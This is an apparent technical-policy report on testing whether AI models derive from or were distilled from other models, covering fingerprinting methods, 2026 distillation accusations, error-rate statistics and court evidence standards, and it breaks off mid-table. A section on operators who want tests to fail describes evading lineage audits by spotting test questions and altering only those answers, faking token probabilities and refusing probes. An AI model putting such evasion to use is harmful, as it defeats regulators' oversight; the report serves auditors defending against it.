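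A model can start from one company's weights and learn its style from another company's model. Vicuna's developers, for example, fine-tuned Llama 2 on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Given the strings optimised on Llama-2-7b, Vicuna-7b-v1.5 produced the target answer 58 percent of the time, the highest rate among the eight descendants, while GPT-3.5 produced it 2 percent of the time. Training on ChatGPT's answers had therefore not hidden Vicuna's descent from Llama 2. Jin and colleagues did not test a model with unrelated weights that had been distilled from Llama 2, so their results can't show how often distillation would cause a false alarm.

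#### Why a shared starting model matters

Students can also pick up traits that do not appear in the training text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on the filtered sequences. A student that had started from the same model as the teacher chose the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from about 12 percent. The preference generally did not transfer to students that had started from a different model.

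A simplified version of their mathematical argument explains why the starting point matters. Let both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's later training move it to $\theta_0+\delta$. For a given input, this changes the teacher's output by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce its squared difference from the teacher's output, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$. Comparing that change with the teacher's gives

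$$\delta\cdot\big(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The step can't point away from the teacher's weights, whatever the input was about. The result doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its $J$ is different.

Traits passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, an exception to the rule that they do not pass between different models. Cloud and colleagues learned from an OpenAI developer that the versions they used had the same initialisation, so the experiment had in effect detected a family link. An official who could fine-tune a suspect model might test for such a link by training it on number sequences from a possible relative and checking whether an odd preference transfers. Nobody has validated this as a lineage test, and a positive result would not distinguish a parent from a sibling.

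The same finding makes the dispute over jobs B and C harder to settle. If C, like B, started from A and then trained on B's answers, it could acquire some of B's peculiarities even if the answers never mentioned them. An official who found B's unusual mistakes in C therefore could not rule out distillation between siblings. The training-order test is a better guide, because in unpublished pilot experiments distillation produced a signal only on a huge scale. But that result would need to be checked on siblings before anyone relied on it here.

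A developer who says that C learned from B's answers should have records of the prompts, the generated answers, the dates and the computing power used to produce them. An official can ask for these records and check whether the dataset is large enough to account for the resemblance. A different vocabulary in C would also suggest distillation, since fine-tuning usually keeps the parent's vocabulary, but a shared vocabulary would prove little if one developer made both models.

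### When a model names another company's product

A model has no special access to its own history, so when asked what it is, it produces a likely answer. People often treat the answer "ChatGPT" or "Claude" as an admission that the model derives from the one it names. TechCrunch reported in December 2024, for example, that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT.

A model may say it is ChatGPT for several reasons. Its developer may have trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, or its training data may include some of the many ChatGPT conversations people have posted online. A hidden system prompt can assign any name. The service may also have passed the question to another company's model, as Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot did with Claude. Descent is possible only if the developer had the other model's weights.

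Suppose 30 percent of models derived from a product still give its name when asked, and 10 percent of unrelated models do too. Giving that name then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of descent. A model that gives its own name is only slightly less likely to be a descendant, with a ratio of about 0.78, because most developers train the product's name away and doing so takes very little training. Asking the same question 100 times would measure more precisely how often the model gives the product's name, but it would not make the answer stronger evidence of descent.

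Lee and colleagues (2025) nevertheless use such slips in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. They try to provoke models into contradicting their stated identities and measure how similar the models' answers are. They conclude that most well-known models show a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions. Without the training records, no one can tell from the slips whether a company deliberately collected a rival's answers or failed to filter them out of web pages.

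### The accusations of 2026

The public disputes of 2026 are mostly about distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so a rival could build on them only after a leak or theft. To distill from these models, a rival needs only accounts to collect their answers. If a Chinese model resembles GPT-6 Astra, distillation is a far more likely explanation than descent. If a model resembles an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.5, descent may be the more likely explanation.

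In September, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else* (Wright, 2026) quotes the agency as calling these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. CISA also said that the Chinese government probably knew of the campaigns and approved them.

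Anthropic's traffic records on Moonshot and DeepSeek can show that someone collected Claude's answers, and perhaps how many. An investigator would need a particular model's training data, or a convincing trace in the model, to show that a company trained it on those answers. Neither company offered another explanation for the traffic when reporters asked.

In October, both companies were also accused of using GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train newer models after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) describes the allegations as based largely on anonymous sources and statements from American AI providers, with no public technical evidence that an outside investigator could reproduce or use to verify them.

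On September 10, JoyIn, a Chinese robotics startup that makes a model called Aether, accused OpenAI of distilling JoyIn's AI systems and copying the space-themed look of its website for the launch of GPT-6 Astra. JoyIn's chief executive, Guo Renjie, wrote in an open letter that the company had begun the process of filing a lawsuit. Wright calls this the first known case of a Chinese developer accusing an American one of distillation. Wright mentions no traffic records or comparisons of the models' answers, and a similar website design is not evidence of distillation.

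OpenAI's response to a different complaint that month shows why a denial is hard to check. A mathematician at New York University asked whether his prompts to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had helped train the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that it was "impossible" for his prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system. Comparing the model's proof with his work could reveal similarities, but only OpenAI's records could show whether the prompts entered the training data.

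## How changes to a model or its outputs make a test miss

Good controls help an investigator avoid finding a link that doesn't exist, but a test can also miss a real one, which is called a *false negative*. This is usually unintentional, for example when the service adds text to every question, the developer trains the model for longer than usual, or the investigator sends too few prompts. An operator who wants to hide the link can also cause a miss on purpose.

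### Different prompt formats

The software around a chat model wraps each message in formatting and often adds a default system prompt. The template for Qwen2.5's instruction-tuned models, for example, inserts a statement that the model is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Base models normally receive the bare text. If an investigator sends the same sentence fragment to a base model and a chat model derived from it, the two models therefore continue different texts.

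Zhang and colleagues measured how much this harms next-token agreement. They scored the same 770 pairs twice, once using each model's recommended prompt format and once using raw prompts for all of them. Each cell gives the AUC, then the true positive rate at a 1 percent false positive rate.

| Source models | Recommended formats | Raw prompts for all |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 0.461; 2.0% | 0.993; 87.8% |
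| Instruction-tuned models | 0.722; 32.7% | 0.991; 93.9% |
| All | 0.556; 19.4% | 0.988; 81.6% |

When the source was a base model and prompt formats were mixed, related pairs tended to score slightly lower than unrelated ones. This is probably because base models from other families received raw text, as the source did, while nearly all of the source's own descendants received chat formatting. The score would then reflect shared formatting more than shared weights. The test detected 2.0 percent of the 49 related pairs with a base source, which is one pair. The published figures don't identify that pair, but it is most likely the only one in which the suspect also received raw prompts.

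An investigator who can run the source and the controls privately can remove most of this problem by prompting them in the suspect's format. That is harder when the service adds a system prompt that the investigator can't see. Stemma, which compares choices among fixed options, was hardly affected by the format, with an AUC of 0.967 for recommended formats and 0.965 for raw prompts.

In the raw-prompt results, next-token agreement separated related pairs from unrelated ones almost perfectly, even though the related pairs included fine-tuned, merged and quantised models. This suggests that Hu, Jiang and colleagues are too pessimistic when they argue, in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, that comparing outputs on random prompts becomes unreliable after further training or quantisation.

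### System prompts, retrieval, sampling and filters

Zhang and colleagues also ran seven instruction-tuned models under 11 alternative settings each. These included system prompts, a role-play as Stephen Hawking, instructions to reason step by step, retrieved passages placed before the question, and changes to how random the sampling was. Adding the same models in their default settings and their seven base models gave 91 instances. Stemma had an AUC of 0.995 and detected 93.5 percent of related pairs at a 1 percent false positive rate, while next-token agreement had an AUC of 0.570 and detected 22.6 percent.

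Stemma's result looks better than its 0.967 on the main benchmark because this comparison was easier. When the source was an instruction-tuned model, 11 of its 12 related suspects were the same model with unchanged weights and different settings. For those sources, next-token agreement still missed more than half of the related pairs. A system prompt alone can therefore cause a negative result on that test.

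Random sampling also adds noise. *Reading Between the Lines* reports that ZeroPrint, which measures how a model's responses shift when someone rewords a question, had an AUC of 0.607 with one response per question and 0.720 with 20. Using more than 20 responses improved the AUC little.

Recording the source's answers under many settings helps a test identify it. Li and colleagues found that ZeroPrint identified the right model 48.1 percent of the time when its reference answers came from one general system prompt, and 78.2 percent when they covered the study's other system prompts. The second comparison also had 12 candidates instead of 27, but that probably explains only a small part of the gain, since the accuracy of their own method, AdaptPrint, rose only from 80.6 to 87.0 percent with the same reduction.

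Some services refuse to answer test questions. Li and colleagues put a commercial-style filter that blocks off-topic questions in front of 18 simulated services. It rejected 133 of 144 questions from LLMmap, 399 of 450 from Model Equality Testing and 112 of 180 from ZeroPrint. It rejected only 3 of 54 from AdaptPrint, which generated questions to suit each service's subject.

Refusals can make a derived model look independent, because Stemma counts unreadable replies, including refusals, as mismatches. Suppose a suspect refuses 60 of 160 questions and repeats the source's mistake on 90 of the other 100. Its score is 0.56, although it matched on 90 percent of the questions it answered. An investigator should report both figures, and shouldn't rely on the higher one if the operator could choose which questions to refuse.

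### Further training

Different kinds of further training weaken different signals. *SoK* (2025), the survey that introduced LeaFBench, breaks down its results by how developers changed the source. LLMmap uses a classifier on eight fixed questions, TRAP uses prompts optimised on the source, and HuRef compares the models' weights. The table gives the AUC for each.

| Change to the source | LLMmap | TRAP | HuRef (weights) |
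|---|---|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 0.535 | 0.619 | 0.984 |
| Training a small set of added weights | 0.566 | 0.661 | 1.000 |
| Quantisation | 0.551 | 0.743 | 1.000 |
| Merging | 0.579 | 0.670 | 0.985 |
| Distillation | 0.515 | 0.567 | 1.000 |

Of the changes to the weights, quantisation affected TRAP least, while distillation left it not far above chance. Changes to the settings had much less effect, and its AUC stayed between 0.697 and 0.762 with different system prompts, sampling or retrieved text. *SoK* concludes that changes to the weights harm black-box tests more than changes to the settings do. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for next-token agreement, which still worked after changes to the weights but failed when the format changed. An investigator therefore can't assume that a change that does little harm to one test will do little harm to another.

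TRAP also worked less well when the source was a base model, with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.71, compared with 0.78 to 0.89 when the source was instruction-tuned. *SoK* suggests that base models give more varied answers, which leaves a weaker pattern to detect. This is a disadvantage in a case about split training jobs, because the earlier job may well have produced a base model.

A test that relies on one kind of behaviour can miss a derived model if further training changes that behaviour. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies models by how their internal activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. This fingerprint survived fine-tuning, quantisation and merging, but changes that break a model's safety training could weaken it. Stemma may have a similar weakness. A developer who trains a model on exam questions to raise its scores could correct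 the mistakes that link it to its source, without intending to hide anything.

The trace that training order leaves in a model does not depend on any one skill, but it fades as training continues. It disappeared in some small models that had become much worse at predicting general text.

### How many prompts a smaller gap takes

Most of these changes reduce the gap between the suspect's agreement with the source and its agreement with the closest control. Under the ordinary z-test, an investigator who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of $\delta$ at the 5 percent level needs about

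$$T\approx\frac{(1.64+0.84)^2\times2\bar p(1-\bar p)}{\delta^2}$$

prompts, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two agreement rates. The 1.64 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Because $\delta$ is squared, cutting the gap from 10 percentage points to 2 means that the investigator needs 25 times as many prompts. The table assumes agreement of around 50 percent and a single control.

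| True gap | Prompts for an 80% chance | Chance with 1,000 prompts | Chance with 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 310 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5 points | 1,200 | 72% | 99% |
| 2 points | 7,700 | 23% | 46% |
| 1 point | 31,000 | 12% | 19% |

With 1,000 prompts and a true gap of two points, the test would miss the link about three times in four. Nikolić and colleagues warn that a negative verdict may mean only that the test had too little power. More prompts help only if the source really leads, because they can't correct a wrong ranking.

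The same arithmetic applies when only a share $s$ of the answers reflects the suspect's usual choice. If the rest match the source and the control equally often, the gap shrinks from $\delta$ to $s\delta$, and the investigator needs $1/s^2$ times as many prompts. For example, if random sampling makes the suspect give its most likely token only 60 percent of the time, a gap of 10 points shrinks to 6, and the investigator needs 2.8 times as many prompts. *SoK* describes a related problem, "signal dilution", in services that combine several models. If half of the answers come from another model, the investigator needs four times as many prompts, or more if that model resembles the control.

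Reporting a confidence interval for the source's lead is more useful than saying only that the result was not significant. If the source leads by one point over 1,000 prompts, the 95 percent interval runs from about −3.4 to 5.4 points, so the true lead could be zero or large enough to matter. With the same lead over 10,000 prompts, the interval would run from −0.4 to 2.4 points, which rules out a large lead under the settings tested.

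### When the operator wants the test to fail

Nikolić and colleagues evaluated their test on developers who don't know its prompts, controls or settings, and they place anyone who adapts to the test "beyond the scope" of their work. Zhang and colleagues allow for an operator who knows how Stemma works but not which questions it will use, and they assume that nobody has altered the model or the service to defeat Stemma. The accuracy figures for both methods therefore don't apply to an operator trying to avoid detection. A developer who declared jobs separately to stay below a threshold may be trying to do that.

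Each type of test relies on an assumption that such an operator could make false.

| Test | What the investigator assumes | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Equality with a reference copy | The service treats test questions like customers' questions | The service may pass although customers get another model |
| Next-token agreement | The first token is the model's own choice | The source's lead shrinks and the test names no parent |
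| Shared mistakes or optimised prompts | The operator does not recognise the questions and change the answers | The suspect scores like an unrelated model |
| Training order | The reported probabilities, or the sampled tokens, are the model's own | The correlation moves toward zero and the p-value rises |
| Text collected passively | Nobody rewrote the text after the model produced it | The text no longer carries a clear trace of the source |

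The training-order test doesn't depend on keeping its method secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues contrast it with an earlier approach that compares a model's performance on its training data and on a held-out set. That approach works only while the held-out set stays private, since a developer who has the set can train on it. Even when the training-order method is public, a service can hide the trace from the test by altering probabilities, but an operator who doesn't know the training order can't alter them to imitate the trace and create a false positive.

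#### What evasion costs

The evidence is mixed on whether evading a test makes the model noticeably worse. *SoK* reports that existing methods had not managed to be both fast and highly effective, but it also cites experiments in which evasion defeated black-box tests with very little loss of usefulness. An official therefore can't infer from a service's good performance that its operator hasn't altered the answers.

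The effect on customers of altering answers to evade a test depends largely on whether the operator can tell test questions from ordinary ones. An operator that recognises the test questions could alter only those answers, which would affect almost nobody but the tester, instead of altering every answer and affecting every customer.

Nikolić and colleagues point out that changing a model enough to remove its resemblance to its parent can cost nearly as much as training a new one. This is reassuring for a company whose rival wants a cheap copy, but less so when the developer has other reasons for doing a lot of further training, as with Composer 2.5. Under California's count, extra training would also add to the total that the developer wants to hide. If model C had already taken $1.1\times10^{26}$ operations to train, using another $10^{25}$ to disguise it would bring the total to $1.2\times10^{26}$,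 though this would matter to the developer only if someone discovered the model's link to its parent.

Some small experiments have tested how well these methods resist interference. For two models, *Reading Between the Lines* altered either the questions or the outputs, and ZeroPrint's similarity between the original and altered versions stayed between 0.865 and 0.913. Showing that the test could still detect the link would require comparing those figures with figures for unrelated models. The simple manipulations in LeaFBench also did little harm to the black-box tests, but most of those tests were already weak, and the manipulations were not tailored to any of them.

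### What an investigator can do

#### Keep the questions private and varied

Zhang and colleagues drew their questions mostly from one public exam and suggest using private questions or a mixture of sources instead. A private collection has to be fairly large. When they selected 40 questions from 1,000 candidates instead of 3,000, Stemma's AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.956, and its performance at low false positive rates fell more clearly. Because the operator may keep a log, the investigator should treat any question sent to the service as no longer private.

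*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) provides some evidence that keeping the owner's questions secret helps. Its researchers tuned versions of Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B to avoid a fingerprint based on the models' internal processing. The simulated evader knew the whole method but not the questions, and the fingerprint remained robust. This is encouraging for an official who has the weights, but it doesn't show that a test based only on written answers would still work after the same tuning.

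For the training-order test, the developer already has every possible probe, because the probes come from its own training data. The official can still choose a random sample and keep the choice secret until the test begins.

#### Send questions that look ordinary

Random sentence fragments and optimised strings look unlike ordinary questions. In Li and colleagues' study, one safety filter classified three of LLMmap's eight questions as attempts to manipulate the model, and another flagged four. Neither flagged any of AdaptPrint's 48 questions. Tailored questions like these can get a test past filters, although AdaptPrint itself doesn't test whether one model derives from another.

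An investigator can also spread questions across accounts and mix them with normal use. That works for 40 multiple-choice questions in four orders but isn't realistic for the millions of requests that a training-order test may need.

#### Check reported probabilities

If a service reports token probabilities, the investigator can compare them with how often it returns each token. A token with a reported probability of 0.30 should usually appear between 272 and 328 times in 1,000 independent samples at the same settings. A count of 400 would show that the reported probability doesn't describe the service's answers. A match would be weaker evidence, since an operator could alter the reported probabilities and the answers consistently.

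#### Run the model on a machine the official controls

Hosting the model independently solves several of these problems. The official chooses the prompt format and sampling settings, reads the probabilities directly, and knows that no filter or second model affects the answers. The official can then use an equality test to check whether the public service behaves like the hosted copy.

The developer may still hand over the wrong weights, as with any reference copy. It may also have trained the model itself to respond differently to likely test questions. Keeping the questions private reduces this second risk.

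#### Compare the weights

An official who can obtain the suspect model's weights should also get the source's and compare the two directly. On LeaFBench, HuRef detected 94.3 percent of related pairs at a 1 percent false positive rate, and another test based on the distribution of weights detected 99.2 percent. The best of the four black-box methods tested there detected 35.6 percent. *AWM* proposes a way to compare weight matrices intended for models that have been changed more heavily, including by extensive continued pretraining, reinforcement learning and pruning. Such changes are closer to what happens when a developer splits a large training run into several jobs.

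### What a negative result means

How strongly a negative result suggests that two models are unrelated depends on how often the test misses related pairs. On its main benchmark, Stemma missed 12.2 percent of related pairs and correctly classified about 99 percent of unrelated ones, so a negative result was about eight times as probable for an unrelated pair as for a related one. Next-token agreement with mixed formats missed 80.6 percent of related pairs. A negative result from that test was only 1.2 times as probable for an unrelated pair, so it was almost no evidence that the models were unrelated.

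An uncooperative operator also makes the first figure unreliable. If operators with a hidden link defeat Stemma half the time, its detection rate falls from 87.8 to about 44 percent, and a negative result becomes less than twice as likely for an unrelated pair as for a related one. An operator with no link to hide has little reason to interfere, so the extra misses occur in the cases an official wants to find. The official also cannot measure how often evasion succeeds, because a successful attempt looks the same as a genuine negative.

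The official can at least check for ordinary causes of a miss, for example by testing a known descendant of the source that has had a similar amount of further training, using the suspect's prompt format and sampling settings. If the test misses the known descendant, its negative result for the suspect is uninformative even if the operator is honest. If it detects several such models, a negative result on a copy of the suspect that the official hosts is reasonable evidence against a link of that kind. A negative result from an interface that the operator controls is still inconclusive.

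## How strong the evidence must be for a compliance decision

A positive result can mislead when an official tests many pairs of models and few of them are related. Most of the flagged pairs may then be unrelated, even if the test rarely makes a mistake.

### Screening 200 models

Suppose a regulator holds declarations for 200 models, which form $200\times199/2=19{,}900$ pairs. If the only related models are ten lineages of five, 100 pairs are related and 19,800 are not. The regulator screens every pair with Stemma, the test based on shared mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' main benchmark, Stemma detected 87.8 percent of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

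| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related pairs | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Unrelated pairs | 198 | 19,602 | 19,800 |

Of the 286 flagged pairs, 88 are related, so a flag is right about 31 percent of the time. The test flags 1 percent of unrelated pairs, but 69 percent of the pairs it flags are unrelated. An official who told a developer that there was only a 1 percent chance its models were unrelated would be confusing these two figures, an error lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

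For a developer, the risk of a false flag grows with the number of comparisons. If errors on different pairs were independent, an unrelated model compared with the 199 others would have a $1-0.99^{199}$ chance, or about 86 percent, of at least one false flag. Stemma's score also depends on which model supplies the questions, so flagging a pair when either direction scores high could nearly double the number of false flags.

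Joining flagged pairs into chains makes the problem worse. Each model has about two false links on average. If these links were randomly distributed, they alone would connect roughly four fifths of the 200 models into one supposed lineage.

The same calculation is shorter with odds. The odds that a pair is related after a flag equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{100}{19{,}800}\times\frac{0.878}{0.01}\approx0.44,$$

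and odds of 0.44 to 1 correspond to a probability of 31 percent. The test multiplies the odds by 88, which is a lot, but they started at 1 to 198.

An official can improve the starting odds that a pair is linked by testing fewer pairs. Suppose 20 developers each made ten models, and only models from the same developer are linked. Testing only same-developer pairs leaves 900 pairs, of which 800 are unrelated, and about 92 percent of flagged pairs would be linked. But models from one developer often share data and methods, so the false positive rate for these pairs may be higher. At a rate of 10 percent, only 52 percent of flagged pairs would be linked. It is safer to skip pairs that would stay below the legal threshold even if they were linked, because this reduces the number of tests without concentrating them on similar models.

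The ratio of 88 is also an average over all flagged pairs, and the ratio for a pair that barely passes the threshold is much lower. Zhang and colleagues report that the average scores of related and unrelated pairs are 2.95 standard deviations apart. If both sets of scores followed bell curves with the same spread, a score exactly at the 1 percent threshold would have a likelihood ratio of only about 12. In the screening example, a pair with that score would have a 6 percent chance of being related.

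### How well the error rate is known

Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that detected the most related pairs without exceeding a 1 percent false positive rate. Their benchmark has 672 unrelated pairs, so the published rate is based on at most six false positives, since seven would be 1.04 percent.

If six of the 672 pairs were false positives, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true false positive rate would run from about 0.3 to 1.9 percent. Screening 200 models could then produce from 65 false flags, with 57 percent of all flags correct, to 380, with 19 percent correct. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the pairs share a model. The same pairs were also used to set the threshold and to measure the errors, which tends to make a test look better than it is. An official should set the threshold on one collection of models and measure the error rate on another.

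Finding no errors at all doesn't show that the rate is zero. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), which presents a method for proving ownership of a model, allows for this when it sets its own threshold. With no false positives in $n$ independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 100 trials, the limit is about 3 percent. *The Shape of Ownership* calculates such a limit separately for three base models and uses the highest.

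*modelDNA* (2026), a tool that compares samples of two models' weights, treats false positives as a defamation risk and reports none in its tests on synthetic models. Its benchmark of real models has 107 unrelated pairs. Even with no false positives on those pairs, the true rate could still be 2.8 percent. To show that a test makes fewer than one error in 19,800 unrelated pairs, a researcher would have to run it on about 59,000 independent ones without an error, and there aren't enough separately trained models to do that.

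### Very small p-values

If the official flagged every pair with a p-value below 0.05, about 990 unrelated pairs would be flagged by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. The resulting threshold of about $2.5\times10^{-6}$ keeps the chance of flagging even one unrelated pair below 5 percent.

A correction for multiple comparisons works only if the p-value refers to the right hypothesis. Next-token agreement tests whether a suspect model agrees equally often with two other models. The test would reject equal agreement for GPT-2 large and GPT-2 medium by such a wide margin that correcting for 19,900 pairs would not prevent a false finding that one derives from the other.

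The training-order test does reject independence, and it can do so at a threshold of $10^{-8}$. At that threshold, we would expect 0.0002 false flags among 19,800 unrelated pairs. By the count in their abstract, Kuditipudi and colleagues obtained p-values of about that size or smaller for 35 of 41 known derivatives, or 85 percent. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of about 85 million, which raises odds of 1 to 198 to roughly 430,000 to 1.

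Those odds hold only if every assumption behind the p-value is true. Suppose that in one unrelated pair in 1,000, the developer reused a data pipeline and random seed, so both models saw the same examples in the same order. The test would flag about 20 of these pairs alongside 85 related ones, so 81 percent of flags would be correct. Lowering the threshold to $10^{-20}$ might not remove any of the 20, because the models in those pairs do depend on the same data order. Once a p-value is this small, the official learns more from checking how the developer shuffled its data than from sending more queries.

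### Model Provenance Sets

Model Provenance Sets, the shuffling test by Qiu and colleagues described earlier, instead tests all the candidate ancestors of one suspect model together. It returns a list of possible ancestors, which may be empty, rather than a verdict on each pair.

For each candidate $i$, let $\bar L_i$ be the share of prompts on which its next token differs from the suspect's, and let $\bar L$ be the average of these shares over all the candidates. The procedure calculates

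$$t_i=\frac{\bar L_i-\bar L}{\hat\sigma_i},$$

where $\hat\sigma_i$ measures how much the difference varies between prompts. The candidate with the lowest $t_i$ goes on the list if the share of shuffles that give a value at least as low (the p-value) is no higher than a chosen level $\alpha$, normally 0.05. The procedure then starts again with the rest, and stops at the first p-value above $\alpha$.

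Suppose five candidates agree with the suspect on 70, 62, 41, 40 and 39 percent of prompts, and only the first two are ancestors. The procedure adds the first to the list because it is almost 20 points above the average of all five. It then adds the second, which is more than 16 points above the average of the remaining four. The highest of the last three is only one point above their average, which is too small a gap to distinguish from chance with 1,000 prompts, so the procedure stops with the right answer.

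#### Published results

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 455 public models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. When a pool of 50 candidates contained a suspect's parent and grandparent, the list included both 96 percent of the time and averaged 2.1 models. When a pool contained one ancestor or none, the test became harder with pool size, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a lookalike. Performance levelled off at between 15,000 and 70,000 prompts, depending on the case, far more than the 3,000 used in the original next-token test.

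They also tested whether a suspect had any ancestor in the pool, and precision and recall stayed above 97 percent for every pool size. When they applied REEF, a white-box test, to each candidate separately, its recall fell to about 10 percent with 50 candidates. They attribute the decline to false matches that accumulate as the pool grows, as in the 200-model example.

#### What the guarantee covers

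If $\mathcal M^*$ is the set of true ancestors and $\hat{\mathcal M}$ is the list, the guarantee is

$$\Pr(\mathcal M^*\subseteq\hat{\mathcal M})\ge1-\alpha$$

as the number of prompts grows without limit. This concerns missed ancestors and puts no limit on false accusations. A procedure that listed every candidate would satisfy it perfectly.

Even for missed ancestors, $\alpha$ doesn't provide the limit the formula suggests. Model Provenance Sets adapts the Model Confidence Set, a technique from economics that removes the worst performers one at a time and keeps the rest. In the original technique, the best model is removed only if the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis, and $\alpha$ limits how often that happens. Model Provenance Sets instead keeps the removed models, so it misses an ancestor when the test fails to reject, and a stricter $\alpha$ makes that more likely. In Qiu and colleagues'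 own experiments, coverage of real ancestors accordingly rose when they loosened $\alpha$.

The proof also defines the true ancestors as the candidates tied for the smallest distance from the suspect. A grandparent is usually further away than a parent, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Some candidate is always the closest, so if the pool contains no real ancestor, the definition counts an unrelated model as one.

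#### When no candidate is an ancestor

The null hypothesis is that all the remaining candidates are equally far from the suspect, which is rarely true even of unrelated models. *TokenPrint* measured average similarity, corrected for shared vocabulary, at 0.17 for models with no documented link, 0.25 to 0.28 for relatives from the same developer, 0.33 for fine-tuned models and their bases, and 0.35 for models trained separately on identical data. If one candidate was trained on the same data as the suspect and nine were not, the null hypothesis is false even if none of these models derives from another.

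With enough prompts, the procedure as written should detect such differences. In the five-candidate example, the third candidate's one-point lead would be about eight standard errors from zero with 100,000 prompts, so the third candidate would go on the list, as would the fourth. Qiu and colleagues used 100,000 prompts but still report short lists.

The same puzzle arises with their "non-infringement score", which is the p-value from the first round. They interpret a high score as evidence that the suspect derives from none of the candidates. For pools without an ancestor, the average score was above 0.85. If the candidates were equally distant from the suspect, p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. If they weren't, the average should be close to zero with so many prompts. The reported average fits neither case, so the code may differ from the written procedure.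 Anyone using the method in a dispute should first run the code on pools with no ancestor.

A high score wouldn't prove independence even if the p-value worked as described. The pool may not contain the real parent, or the test may have too little power. The candidates may also all be equally related to the suspect. If a developer filled the pool with ten lightly trained siblings of model C, they could all be about equally close to C, and C would get a high score even though every candidate was related to it.

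### Where each error rate comes from

An error rate applies to the kinds of models and operators in the study that measured it.

| Test | Model sizes | Kinds of derivation | Basis of the false positive rate | Assumed operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token agreement | 30 million to 4 billion | Mostly public fine-tunes | Two benchmarks and the choice of controls | Doesn't know the prompts, controls or settings |
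| Model Provenance Sets | 135 million to 3 billion | Fine-tunes declared by their uploaders, over one or two generations | Pools of up to 100 public models | No evasion tested |
| Stemma | 1.7 to 14 billion | Fine-tuning, merging, quantisation, distillation | At most six errors in 672 pairs | May know the method but not the questions, and doesn't alter answers |
| Training order | 1 to 12 billion | Fine-tuning, preference training, averaging, continued pretraining | The developer's random shuffle | May know the method, but supplies genuine probabilities |
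| Weight comparison, exact version | 7 and 70 billion | Fine-tuning, including one case with 750 billion further tokens | Random starting weights | Doesn't reorder the model's internal units |

For the first three tests, the false positive rate was observed on particular collections of models. Nikolić and colleagues say they can't derive a mathematical limit on errors that arise when unrelated models are similar or the controls are poor. For the last two tests, the rate follows from a random process, so it should hold at any size as long as the process was random. For all five, the chance of detecting a link has to be measured experimentally.

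None of this research tested output-based methods on a model close to the size of Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, about 74 times as many as the largest model in Stemma's benchmark. Stemma's false positive rate could well be higher for frontier models, because accurate models share more mistakes. The training-order test may work better on frontier models, since larger models seem to retain more of their recent training data.

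Split pretraining is a harder case for the similarity tests. Most of the related pairs in their benchmarks involve light customisation, but Stemma's benchmark includes Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, whose base Alibaba made by training Qwen2.5 on trillions of further tokens. It is the suspect model in two of the 98 related pairs, and the published results don't show whether the test caught them. The best published evidence for split pretraining comes from the training-order test, which still found a trace after 2.3 trillion tokens of further training.

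Regulators could get a more relevant error rate than one measured on small public models by asking large developers to provide models with known histories, including siblings and models from separately declared training jobs. Thirty frontier models would give 435 pairs, but the error rate would be much less precise because those pairs would share the same 30 models and come from perhaps five or six developers.

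### What courts ask of such evidence

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert in US federal court must show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. The rule doesn't mention error rates, but in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) the Supreme Court included a method's known or potential error rate among the factors a judge may consider. The others it listed are whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it.

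Next-token agreement would be vulnerable on the third question because its p-value is the error rate for a claim about agreement, while the expert would be testifying about descent. Stemma has a measured error rate, but a defence lawyer could point out that it comes from much smaller models, run by people who had nothing to hide. The training-order test is the strongest here because its error rate follows from the shuffling of the training data, provided someone can show that the data was shuffled.

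California and New York enforce their AI laws through civil actions by the attorney general, so state courts' own rules on scientific evidence matter. New York courts ask whether a new scientific technique is generally accepted in its field, and California courts apply a similar test. Most lineage tests date from 2025 or 2026, so general acceptance would be difficult to show.

The amount of proof required depends on the type of case. In an ordinary American civil case, the claimant has to show that a fact is more likely than not. Some civil claims need "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts don't attach numbers to the two higher standards. The 95 and 99 percent figures in the table only illustrate how the required likelihood ratio depends on the starting odds.

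| Starting odds that the pair is related | Ratio for 50% | Ratio for 95% | Ratio for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
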